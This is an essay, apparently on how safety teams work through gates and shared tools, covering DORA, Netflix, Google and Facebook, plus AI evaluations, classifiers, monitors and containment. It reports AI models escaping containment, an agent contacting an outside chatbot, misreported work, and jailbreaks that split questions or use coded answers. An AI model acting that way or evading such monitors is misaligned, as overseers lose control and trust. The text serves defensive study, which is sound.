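DORA sorted respondents into groups from low to elite performers. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. If anything, its data supported the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, rarer releases that fail more often. Respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers, so a company can probably gain something just by explaining its existing process better.

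These are correlations from a single point in time. Organisations often add approvals after a run of failures, as DORA says, which would produce the same pattern even if the boards did some good. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, mailing lists and social media, then asked them to pass the survey on. The sample therefore leans towards people who know DevOps, who may be inclined to blame approval boards. Respondents also estimated their own failure rates. The link between change approval and performance was significant at p < 0.05, while most others in the study reached p < 0.001.

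*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, went further, concluding that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*). But the book is not independent confirmation, because it drew on earlier surveys from the same programme, which were run between 2014 and 2017 according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

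Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a milder result from separate research. Effective change management was associated with much better availability, but sending every change to a board was not, and it had no correlation with failure rates either. This suggests that the mistake is treating low-risk changes the same as dangerous ones.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had better data, because it could examine firms' records. It analysed more than a million changes that financial companies made in 2019, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident, yet boards approved over 90% of them, and some boards had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The regulator suspected that boards were coordinating changes, like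 "flight control", more than checking them. It also found that firms with longer-established governance had higher success rates, according to Regulation Tomorrow. So the review is evidence against boards that approve nearly everything, but not against oversight in general.

None of this research measured the kind of harm an AI safety team worries about. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and needs repair, so an update that made a chatbot encourage users' delusions but never crashed it would count as a success.

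DORA's advice has the same gap. Its *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change, with automated tests and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. A colleague is well placed to catch an error, because both engineers want the code to work. But if the danger comes from a feature that the whole team wants to ship, the colleague has the same deadline and the same reasons to overlook the danger. DORA keeps a role for boards in decisions that trade speed against business risk, and the hardest AI launches require such decisions.

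### Netflix's ten-minute application

Netflix's security staff first tried to get flaws fixed one at a time. According to tl;dr sec, developers received "high priority" requests from several security teams at once and couldn't tell which to do first. The company moved towards an approach that Chan called "guardrails instead of gates" on The Secure Developer.

*Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale* (Thomas, 2022) describes how this worked when Netflix was building software for its film and television studio. Developers faced too many security requirements, and the checklists meant to help them made things worse. The security team noticed that one protection, a very reliable login system, reduced nearly every risk an application faced. So it supplied a gateway called Wall-E that handled logins, instead of asking each team to build its own system. With Wall-E and other shared tools,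 a developer could turn an empty project into a secure application on the internet in under ten minutes, usually without a manual security review.

Developers adopted the Wall-E gateway mainly because they saw that applications using it reached users sooner. Netflix estimated that it saved days, if not weeks, per application. *The Show Must Go On* (Hasnain, 2021) quotes Netflix's own account that developers "didn't necessarily care" about the security motive. Teams outside the studio also began to take an interest.

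Part of that saving came from a shorter security review. The security team could offer this reward only because it already required reviews, so the gate gave other teams a reason to use the paved road. A safety team that gives up its reviews before anyone has adopted its tools loses that incentive.

Permissions were another success. Bengtson and McPeak explain in *Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise @Netflix* that each new application got a standard set covering 90% to 95% of what developers usually needed. Most applications would use less than this, so Repokid, the permission-trimming program, checked usage records and removed the unused permissions. This saved developers from filing requests and the security team from guessing in advance what each application needed. A forgotten application would eventually lose all its permissions, which is valuable because nobody is fixing its flaws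 any more.

Teams could decline the paved road. If a team needed unusually broad permissions, Netflix could give it a separate cloud account, so that a break-in would stay inside that account. Bengtson and McPeak compare this to a firebreak. The separate account lets the team keep its freedom while putting fewer other people at risk.

Netflix's tools were optional, but some protections applied to everyone. The company replaced permanent access keys with temporary ones and, across its whole environment, stopped applications from borrowing each other's permissions. The second change broke some things, including the company's Cassandra database.

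### Tools that developers didn't want

Thomas is unusually frank about failures. The security team built a secure data store that failed because it didn't solve the problem developers had. It built a system for detecting unusual behaviour just because it could. Repokid replaced an earlier attempt called Repoman, and two projects to control access became too complicated. From those, Thomas concluded that reducing risk matters, but engineers shouldn't "overindulge" it by adding ever finer controls.

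Thomas thinks developers should be able to tell whether a tool applies to them without consulting a specialist. The tool should need few settings, ideally none, and should solve a whole problem for them, since they gain little if they still have to fill out a form. It should also give the same protection every time and produce evidence that it does. A reviewer who knows that every application behind the gateway has a sound login can stop checking logins and look for less predictable problems.

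### Google puts the checklist into code

Google's site reliability engineers keep its large services running. Before they took over a service from its developers, they did a production readiness review, described in Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*. One to three engineers worked through a checklist. They asked, for instance, whether an update would affect too much of the system at once, and whether the service reported its errors to the central logs. The engineers and developers then fixed the problems together. A service could run without passing, but its developers had to look after it themselves, which gave them a reason to seek the review.

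The reviews were thorough but slow. Each service typically took two or three engineers two or three quarters, and teams waited months for a review to begin. Developers also wasted effort because each team rebuilt features such as logging to meet the same standard.

So Google put the requirements into shared frameworks, ready-made code that developers build on, with one for each of its main programming environments. The frameworks included logging, monitoring and protection against overload. One engineer could usually take on a service built with them in one quarter, compared with between four and nine engineer-quarters before, not counting the work of building the frameworks. Developers whose services would never have reached the front of the queue could use the same code.

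Google kept the reviews, and its engineers examined some services after launch and joined other projects at the design stage. These figures describe practice from about a decade ago, and Google has since rewritten the book they come from.

### Safer code by default

Google's work on Android goes further by changing the language engineers write in. In C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers exploit such mistakes to take over devices. Rust is a newer language, and its compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects most of these mistakes. Engineers using Rust therefore avoid them without having to remember a rule.

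Android's engineers focused on writing new code in safer languages instead of rewriting all the old code. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025, memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The share had been above 70% in 2019. A share can fall because other flaws become more common, but a drop this large is hard to explain that way.

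| Rust compared with C++ on Android | Result |
|---|---|
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | About a quarter as frequent |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Revisions before approval | About 20% fewer |
| Density of memory-safety flaws, compared with C and C++ | More than 1,000 times lower |

A rollback withdraws a change that has caused trouble, so the safer language also saved developers a lot of disruption. To make the comparison fair, Vander Stoep matched changes by size and counted only those by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. But engineers weren't assigned a language at random. If they chose Rust for new, self-contained projects and C++ for work on old, tangled code, some of the difference would come from the projects rather than the language.

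The 1,000-fold figure needs the most caution because it rests on a single flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in C and C++. Even if the Rust code had five more undiscovered flaws, the difference would still be more than 800-fold. A bigger uncertainty is that people have spent far longer looking for flaws in C and C++ code. Rust's advantage is probably very large, but its exact size is unknown.

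Android's engineers caught that one flaw before any public release. Android's memory allocator, the software that assigns memory to programs, would have stopped an attacker from exploiting it anyway, so the company was right to keep a second layer of protection. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows some riskier operations that engineers need for tasks such as controlling hardware. Vander Stoep considers a complete ban on unsafe blocks unworkable and describes extra training for the people who write them.

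### Building one at an AI company

Suppose product teams at an AI company keep building agents that work in customers' email, calendars and files. The safety team can start by reading a year of its own reviews and incident reports and counting how often each problem comes up. If 14 of 40 reviews found an agent with permanent access to far more data than it needed, that hazard is a good one to remove. A frightening problem that has come up only once is better handled with a careful review.

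Next, the safety team builds a shared component that makes the mistake difficult. Here, the component could give an agent access only to the files its current task requires, and end that access after an hour. Because the product team never handles a permanent key, it can't leak one.

Whether the component saves time depends on how many launches use it. If it takes 100 days to build and 40 days a year to maintain, and saves reviewers and developers four days per launch, it needs 35 launches to make up that time in the first year and ten a year after that. With only five launches a year, the company would save time by reviewing each one, though preventing a severe harm may justify the extra work.

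The component then has to become the easiest choice. It could come installed in the template developers use to start a new agent. It should renew access automatically during long jobs, as Netflix's credential tool did, because developers whose agent stops working at 3 a.m. will go back to permanent keys. The safety team can also promise a shorter review to anyone who uses it. The team will learn more from watching two product teams try an early version than from asking them whether they like the idea.

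Once the component is available, the safety team should measure both its use and its effect. Chan treats each tool as a hypothesis that adoption will lead to better security. If 45 of 50 agents use the component and reviewers find excessive access as often as before, the component needs changing. If the problem has disappeared from those 45, the safety team should talk to the developers of the other five, who may have an unusual need or may never have heard of the component.

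The company should restrict the old way only after that. When Chan's team dealt with passwords in Netflix's code, it campaigned for the new tool before it began formally flagging the old practice. The AI company could first block new permanent keys, then set a date on which existing ones expire. It can ban permanent keys and still follow Chan's rule that a paved road is optional, because a product team could build its own access system without them.

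### What a paved road leaves out

This method works for hazards that are known, keep recurring and have a fix in code. A component can limit which files an agent opens, but it can't ensure that the agent accurately reports what it did with them. Evaluations and classifiers can help with that kind of problem, but they don't eliminate it the way Rust eliminates most memory errors.

Building tools also takes different skills from finding flaws. Thomas warns against assuming that a successful security team can make good products without help, which involves learning what users want and designing something simple. Automating a bad process makes it worse.

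The tools need maintenance, and bringing older systems up to standard is slow. Netflix had been promoting guardrails for over a decade when *Securing Distributed Cache* (Goel, Rangarajan and Fu, 2025) described the work of adding security to one of its systems, which handles 400 million requests a second. The work included managing certificates and tracking down the extra load that security checks caused.

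Most of the praise for paved roads comes from people who built them. Engineers at Netflix and Google know their systems better than any outsider, but they have reasons to present their work well, and conferences rarely feature talks about tools that nobody used. Neither company compares its results with those of a similar company that kept its gates. Both could also afford large teams to build internal tools. A safety team of six should expect to build paved roads for only one or two narrow tasks, and to choose those tasks carefully.

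Unusual projects remain the hardest case. In the talk, Thomas warns about "paved roads next to steep cliffs", where a team with different needs suddenly has no support. At an AI company, the unusual team is often the one working on a new capability, so the shared tools help least where people understand the hazards least. Reviewers should spend the time a paved road saves them on these projects.

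The company also has to decide who is responsible when a team that declined the tools causes harm. Thomas doubts that the arrangement works well if the security team is still responsible. Holding the product team responsible gives it a reason to think hard before declining the tools, but the people harmed may be customers who had no say in the choice. A product team should therefore need approval to decline the tools for a launch that could do severe or irreversible damage.

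## Building the evaluations, classifiers and monitors that product teams use

When a hazard can't be fixed in code, somebody has to test for it and watch for it in every product. The safety team can build one set of tools for all the product teams instead of leaving each to write its own tests and filters, since few of them would know the attacks well. This shared safety infrastructure usually includes evaluation suites, classifiers, monitors, contained test environments and tools for handling incidents.

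### What each tool does

An evaluation suite is a set of tests that runs automatically on every version of a model. It might contain 2,000 dangerous requests that the model should refuse, 2,000 harmless ones that sound alarming, and some simulated office tasks in which the model could exceed its permissions. The product team finds out overnight whether yesterday's change made the model worse, while the change is still easy to undo. The safety team decides what counts as worse and gets comparable results for every version. OpenAI replays records of past work in its coding agent, Codex, to see how a new model tends to behave, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Using real work should make it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

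A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that reads users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. When the safety team builds it, the product team doesn't have to write its own filter. The safety team also chooses what the classifier blocks and sees what attackers are trying.

Monitors track what a model or agent does while it works. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring that run from probes of the model's internal activity, through an AI reviewer and investigating agents, to human staff. A product team with a good monitor can learn that its agent is misbehaving before a customer complains, and the safety team sees hazards nobody thought to test for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026, and OpenAI has since widened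 it.

In a contained test environment, engineers can run an unproven model without giving it access to anything valuable. They don't have to ask permission for each experiment, and the safety team controls what the model can reach. The containment also needs testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to confine a program.

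Incident tools help staff stop a misbehaving model and work out what happened. OpenAI's training halt, which began on September 20, shows why speed matters. An agent working on a training task had sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for another two and a half hours.

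In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping AI jobs. It cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, the most capable research models stop too. This may annoy researchers, but otherwise the models would keep running with no way to stop them.

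OpenAI also pauses the work automatically if a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet, because a faster switch doesn't help while people are still deciding whether to use it.

Product teams can use incident records to avoid each other's mistakes. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

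### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's published figures for several versions of one classifier system show what a product team gives up in exchange for the protection. The system defends against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. It covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Staff write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may discuss. For instance, it may help with college chemistry homework but not with making a chemical weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the researchers use these rules to generate large numbers of artificial examples, then train the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate more examples.

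Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports that the prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version was much more usable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while adding 23.7% to computing use and refusing an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

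For a product that spends $10 million a month on computing, that would add about $2.4 million. The system would also refuse 3,800 more of every million harmless requests. A product manager could reasonably object, since almost none of the users affected are interested in nerve gas. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

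The system was also vulnerable because one classifier read the request and another read the answer. An attacker could split a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces or have the model answer in a private code. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that read both sides of the conversation together. This more than halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but used 50% more computing power.

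To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front, which checked all the traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the expensive one. Because suspicious conversations were now checked again rather than refused, the cheap classifier could be overcautious. In the final version, they replaced it with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run because it does a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it writes.

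| Version | Extra computing, with the older design as 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one second | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

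The reduction in computing costs is the most convincing result. The final version adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a model, which cuts the monthly bill in the example from $2.4 million to about $100,000.

The other improvements are less clear. Anthropic describes an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for the older design in their own comparison, which would make the fall only about a third. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

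The newer design's vulnerability rate is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have produced about four successes on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounty, and the versions didn't all guard the same model. Still, in more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the test questions. Experts outside the bounty programme had found one against the version with two classifiers.

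Lower compute overhead made wider use practical. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic tried the final version on real conversations with its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as guarding that model. The evidence that overhead was the obstacle is the researchers' own account, not a count of products before and after. Their account is easy to believe, because a product team has good reason to ask for an exemption from a safeguard that needs 24% extra compute but may not bother if it needs only 1%.

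### Auto-review in Codex

In April 2026, OpenAI released a tool for Codex whose main attraction is that it interrupts users less. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files and run commands. Until then, users could either approve each action outside the sandbox or give Codex full access. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the constant approval requests made people less safe, because frustrated users switched to full access.

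Auto-review has a separate AI agent, instead of the user, decide whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and Auto-review judged the other 720. It approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asked the user about the other three. The old approval mode would have interrupted the user 720 times.

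Within weeks, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app, and its share was growing. OpenAI also uses it, with sandboxing and a system for identifying agents, to keep agents running for long periods.

This is good evidence that engineers liked the tool, but it covers OpenAI's employees, not its customers. Counting tokens also gives more weight to long unattended jobs, which suit Auto-review best, so the share of people using it may have been smaller than the share of tokens.

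Adoption also doesn't show that the tool makes good decisions. An approval rate of 99% could mean that nearly every action was harmless or that the reviewer was lenient. Trębacz and colleagues say the tool catches "many" of the actions that a person would want to stop. It is probably worse than a careful human who reads all 720 requests. But a tired human may approve the last 600 without reading them, and full access would not have stopped any of the unwanted actions.

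### From optional to required

By November, after the July incident, OpenAI generally required employees who used Codex to have Auto-review on, 日本時事新聞 reports. This sequence fits the other changes OpenAI made that year, but it doesn't prove that the incident caused this particular rule.

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards when they reached Hugging Face's systems in July. This was because a cybersecurity test with every safeguard on may measure the safeguards instead of the model. But reducing them left the company more dependent on containment, which failed.

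OpenAI responded by taking the training of its most capable models offline. It placed barriers around individual programs, the machines they run on and the whole network. It also began monitoring all activity by its most capable research models and all internal use of models with tools. Engineers can no longer exempt an experiment from these protections because they think it is too small to need them.

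Astra's Critical rating in September had a similar effect. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) reported that the model needed additional safety measures before launch, and that its rating meant the people building and testing it had to work with safeguards too.

OpenAI changes its mix of safeguards as a model approaches release. During research, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model to behave safely. Once employees use the model for real work, the model can reach the company's internal messages and source code, so containment protects less and OpenAI depends more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. The classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons have the same settings for employees as for the public. After release, people and AI agents also search for users who spread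 their misuse over several accounts, which a classifier that checks one conversation at a time would miss.

A safety team can prepare for this kind of change by getting its tools into use before an incident. After one, executives want something they can order everyone to do by next week, and a tool that engineers already use is a much better candidate than one that exists only in a proposal. Auto-review had been in daily use for over two months before the July incident.

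Making a tool compulsory makes it harder for its maintainers to spot problems. When engineers could choose whether to use it, low use was a sign that the tool was slow or confusing. Once they have to use it, even a bad tool may show 100% adoption. The safety team should keep measuring how much time the tool adds and how many people ask for exemptions, or it may not notice that engineers have started looking for ways around it.

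### Sources of leverage, and how to lose them

Building shared tools gives a safety team several kinds of leverage over product teams, including control over the defaults. If every new product starts with the shared classifier switched on, a manager who wants it off has to ask and give a reason, and most won't bother.

The safety team can lose this advantage if the default is bad. Suppose the classifier adds half a second to every answer. The voice assistant's developers write a faster filter, two other product teams copy it, and within a year the shared classifier protects mainly the products that nobody has updated. Forbidding replacements would protect the safety team's position but might leave the voice assistant too slow to use. A better rule lets a product team use its own filter if the filter passes the same tests and sends the safety team the same data.

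A safety team also gains leverage by being responsible for the measurements. When an evaluation finds that a new model misreports its work in 4% of tasks, up from 2%, the discussion starts from that number. Without it, a researcher has only an impression to weigh against a product manager's sales forecast. Internal tests before the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra gave OpenAI's researchers specific faults to point to.

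Once a score affects launches, product teams will try to improve it. They may train the model on tasks that resemble the tests, which improves its performance on those tasks but not elsewhere. They may also build a rival evaluation that gives more favorable results. The safety team can keep some tests private and replace them regularly. It should also compare scores with what monitors find in real use, and replace a test if its scores improve but incidents don't decrease.

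Monitors and classifiers also give the safety team usage data from every product. The team may be the first to notice, for example, that students are asking a homework assistant about medication. It can then take the problem to the product team with real examples, which are hard to dismiss as hypothetical.

A safety team that builds these tools risks spending its time answering other teams' requests. If monitors produce 500 alerts a week and each takes 15 minutes, clearing them takes 125 hours, or about three people working full time. Those people then have no time to investigate why the alerts keep happening. Product teams should handle the routine alerts about their own products, while the safety team handles the serious ones and checks a sample of the rest.

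A safety team has more influence when a launch date depends on its tool. At OpenAI, a product team whose model has a High rating needs a working safeguard before it can launch, so the people who can supply one have good reason to ask to join the planning meetings. Such a safeguard can be more valuable to a product team than marketing. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocked the jailbreak that led to recent US export controls.

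This leverage turns into pressure on the safety team if the tool isn't ready. If the company promised a classifier that stops 95% of attacks, and a week before launch it stops 91%, everyone is waiting for the safety team. Its members also want their work to ship, and may talk themselves into accepting 91%. The safety team should write down the required figure months earlier, before anyone is waiting, and someone who didn't build the classifier should run the final test.

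Setting thresholds may be the least visible form of influence over what ships. A classifier typically gives each conversation a score and blocks those above a threshold. At one setting, it might block 98 of every 100 attacks and 40 of every 10,000 harmless requests. At a looser setting, it might block 90 attacks and five harmless requests. Whoever chooses the setting decides how many more attacks to let through in order to block fewer harmless requests, often without a launch review.

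Product teams will want to negotiate. They can name customers who are unhappy about refusals, but no one can name the victims of an attack that hasn't happened. A series of small concessions can then remove much of the protection without anyone deciding to remove it.

Product teams are sometimes right that a classifier blocks too much. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A classifier that keeps refusing ordinary biology questions drives legitimate researchers to other products, possibly ones with weaker protection. But whether an 85% cut is an excellent correction or a serious mistake depends on how many dangerous requests now get through. Before changing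 a threshold, a company should require figures for both the reduction in blocks and the dangerous requests let through, and it should decide in advance who can approve the change.

### Do better safety tools just speed up releases?

A serious objection to this work is that it mainly helps companies release dangerous models sooner. If a company will release a model once its expected harm falls below a fixed level, a classifier that stops 95% of misuse lets it release a model that would be twenty times as harmful without the classifier. The public is then no safer than before, and its safety now depends on the classifier continuing to work.

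The published cases give this argument some support. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review makes OpenAI more confident about running long tasks without a person watching, so the tool has probably increased how much agents do unsupervised. Anthropic's cheaper classifiers also removed a commercial reason to hesitate. The newsletter post *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by thezvi, warns that a company that keeps patching small issues is "sitting on a time bomb". The patches fix the problems people can see while everyone gets used to more capable models.

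Some of these tools also give companies reasons to stop, as OpenAI's monitors did in September. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said publicly that its stronger evidence requirements slow releases but make it more confident about going ahead.

The newsletter post quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who was encouraged that the company had taken down a "well loved" internal system for more testing, even though this slowed the company's own work. The post's author thought it was bad news that such a decision counted as good news. That seems fair, because testing a system after it misbehaves is sensible but isn't evidence that the company would give up an important product.

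The objection also assumes that the company would delay the launch if it had no safeguard. Some companies would, particularly if their own rules or a regulator required it, but others would release the model with a weaker filter. In that case, a good classifier prevents harm even if it brings the launch forward by a month.

The objection is strongest for classifiers, which mostly make it easier to approve a launch. Evaluations and monitors can count against a launch if executives act on bad results. A safety team can also try to stop the company from using every safety improvement to ship faster. For instance, it could get executives to agree that when a new classifier halves the number of successful attacks, the maximum number allowed for the next launch falls too. Product teams will resist because they were hoping to use the extra safety margin to launch a more capable model.

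A safety team can check whether the objection applies to its own company by listing the last ten times one of its tools produced a bad result before a launch and finding out what happened to each launch. If all ten launches went ahead on the original date with no changes, the tools are mostly helping the company ship.

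## Proposing product changes without the power to approve them: Facebook's integrity teams

Facebook's integrity teams worked to reduce abuse and misinformation on the platform. They often had evidence of a problem and a tested fix, but they needed other departments' approval to change the product. Leaked documents, interviews with former staff and court cases against Meta (the company's name since 2021) show how some of their proposals went from the first evidence to the final decision.

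### How Facebook ranked posts

Facebook's software ranks posts in the News Feed by predicting how likely a user is to like, share or comment on each one, multiplying each prediction by a weight, and adding up the results. The post with the highest total comes first. Meta calls this formula its "value model", according to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief from school districts suing the company.

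In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report how the company scored them. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how the people involved knew each other.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a significant comment on it. With those points as weights, the photo scores 0.4. A post insulting the user's political party might have a 2% chance of a like but a 5% chance of a significant comment, so it scores 1.52 and appears first.

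Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the new ranking would bring friends and family closer, and he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to internal documents, the company was also responding to a decline in commenting and posting. Company researchers soon found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. One Polish party's social media staff estimated that the change had shifted their posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

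### Common Ground and the integrity teams

Facebook created its integrity teams in 2017 and placed them around the company to fight fake news, spam and fake accounts. A task force called Common Ground, with members from several parts of the company, worked directly on polarization. Chris Cox, the chief product officer and a top deputy to Zuckerberg, championed both efforts, as Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) report in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*.

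The integrity teams started with evidence from a 2016 presentation, in which a Facebook researcher reported that the site's own recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups.

Common Ground decided not to try to change anyone's beliefs. It proposed, for example, that the moderators of a parenting group could move a fight about vaccines into a temporary subgroup. It also wanted Facebook to recommend a wider range of groups. The team warned that such features might reduce engagement, and described some of its own proposals as "antigrowth". The warning was honest, but it gave sceptical executives their main objection.

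### The "Eat Your Veggies" review

Every significant integrity change to the ranking had to pass a review that employees nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Engineering managers and representatives of the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments all had to approve the change. If they couldn't agree, Zuckerberg decided. But people familiar with the process told Horwitz and Seetharaman that disapproval from the policy or communications staff could be enough to end a project.

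Requiring unanimous approval can block most proposals even when each department approves most of them. If five departments each independently approve 80% of proposals, all five will approve only about a third. Real departments influence each other, so the exact figure would differ, but each additional department can reject a proposal that the others approved.

Facebook's safety team had to get its own product changes past reviewers who asked how they would affect publishers, politicians and growth, whereas at the gates described so far, a reviewer checks whether a product team's launch is safe. Growth teams faced review too. According to *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal memo that a departing employee posted in December 2020, all significant News Feed launches went through a review that included public policy staff. But a change that raises engagement is easier to argue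 for, because every department understands the benefit.

The company had reasons for the review. Lindsey Shepard, a product-marketing director who helped set it up, said that some engineers had overreacted to the 2016 US election and that colleagues reasonably feared those engineers' politics might influence the platform. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, said he wanted to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process. Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, wrote in *Investments to Fight Polarization* that critics had faulted technology companies for failing to anticipate how people would use their products.

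The worry about political bias had some basis. Integrity staff had found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a rule against clickbait headlines affected conservatives more. Even if an engineer sincerely called that rule neutral, a conservative publisher could reasonably want someone else to check it.

Kaplan's department did much of the checking, which conflicted with its other job of keeping governments happy. The departing employee proposed a firewall under which policy staff would explain decisions to politicians but have no part in making them. Twitter already had this arrangement, according to a colleague's comment. Another colleague agreed with many of the points but feared that the proposal could "hasten our own demise" by provoking governments.

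### Sparing Sharing

Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had led work on Netflix's recommendation system, took over the News Feed integrity team in January 2017. He soon began pushing to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Under Facebook's ranking, someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more effect than someone who did so on 15. The most active accounts were also much more partisan on average. Some were active for 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were run by bots or by people working in shifts.

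Uribe's team proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of posts that these accounts favoured disproportionately. The team's data scientists thought it could also help counter spam and campaigns like Russia's in 2016. Kaplan and other executives objected that it would penalise people who were innocently enthusiastic. People familiar with the discussion recalled Kaplan asking about a Girl Scout troop that shared heavily to sell cookies. Kaplan didn't remember the example, but said he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings.

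Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead, but to cut the weighting by 80%. If the original change would have halved a post's reach, the weaker version might have reduced it by about 10%. He also asked the team not to bring him something like that again, according to people briefed on the meeting. Uribe left the company within the year, frustrated that executives judged integrity changes by their effect on American politics. He said the same kind of change often affected the other political side more in other countries.

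A safety team that wants to know its real influence should record how strong each change was when proposed and when shipped. If it only listed approved proposals, it would count Sparing Sharing as a success.

Negative reviews from the policy team stopped another project, a system for classifying hyperpolarised content. This may have been a bigger loss than it looked, because teams can use a classifier to measure a problem even if executives never let them use it to demote posts. The "Eat Your Veggies" review also stopped an effort to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait. That decision is easier to defend, since clickbait about celebrities misleads readers in the same way.

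### The fight over reshares

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Facebook's data showed that these posts were helping to spread false information. Frances Haugen, a former product manager who disclosed many internal documents, said the company rejected the idea because it would have reduced the amount of content on the platform. In the Bloomberg News article *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said the company does limit such posts, but rarely, because the method also affects harmless ones.

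Data scientists then found a narrower target, the boost that the ranking gave a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, lowering that boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. By then it had faced months of criticism over how election protesters had used the platform before the riot at the US Capitol on January 6.

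Not everyone who worried about political interference liked this kind of fix. The departing employee who proposed the firewall also posted a note criticising "de-amplification", using a simplified version of the ranking formula:

V = γ₁ × upstream + γ₂ × downstream

Here V is a post's score, "upstream" is the predicted engagement of the person who sees it, and "downstream" is the predicted engagement of the people it reaches afterwards. Ordinary demotions lower γ₁, while de-amplification lowers γ₂. The employee argued that the downstream prediction already allowed for demotions that would apply later in the chain, and that lowering γ₂ as well would therefore show users more bad content, for the same level of engagement, than a better-targeted method would. The note was tentative, and the early tests had shown a real benefit, but an executive could have had technical as well as commercial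 doubts about the reshare proposals.

### Why a 90% demotion could fail

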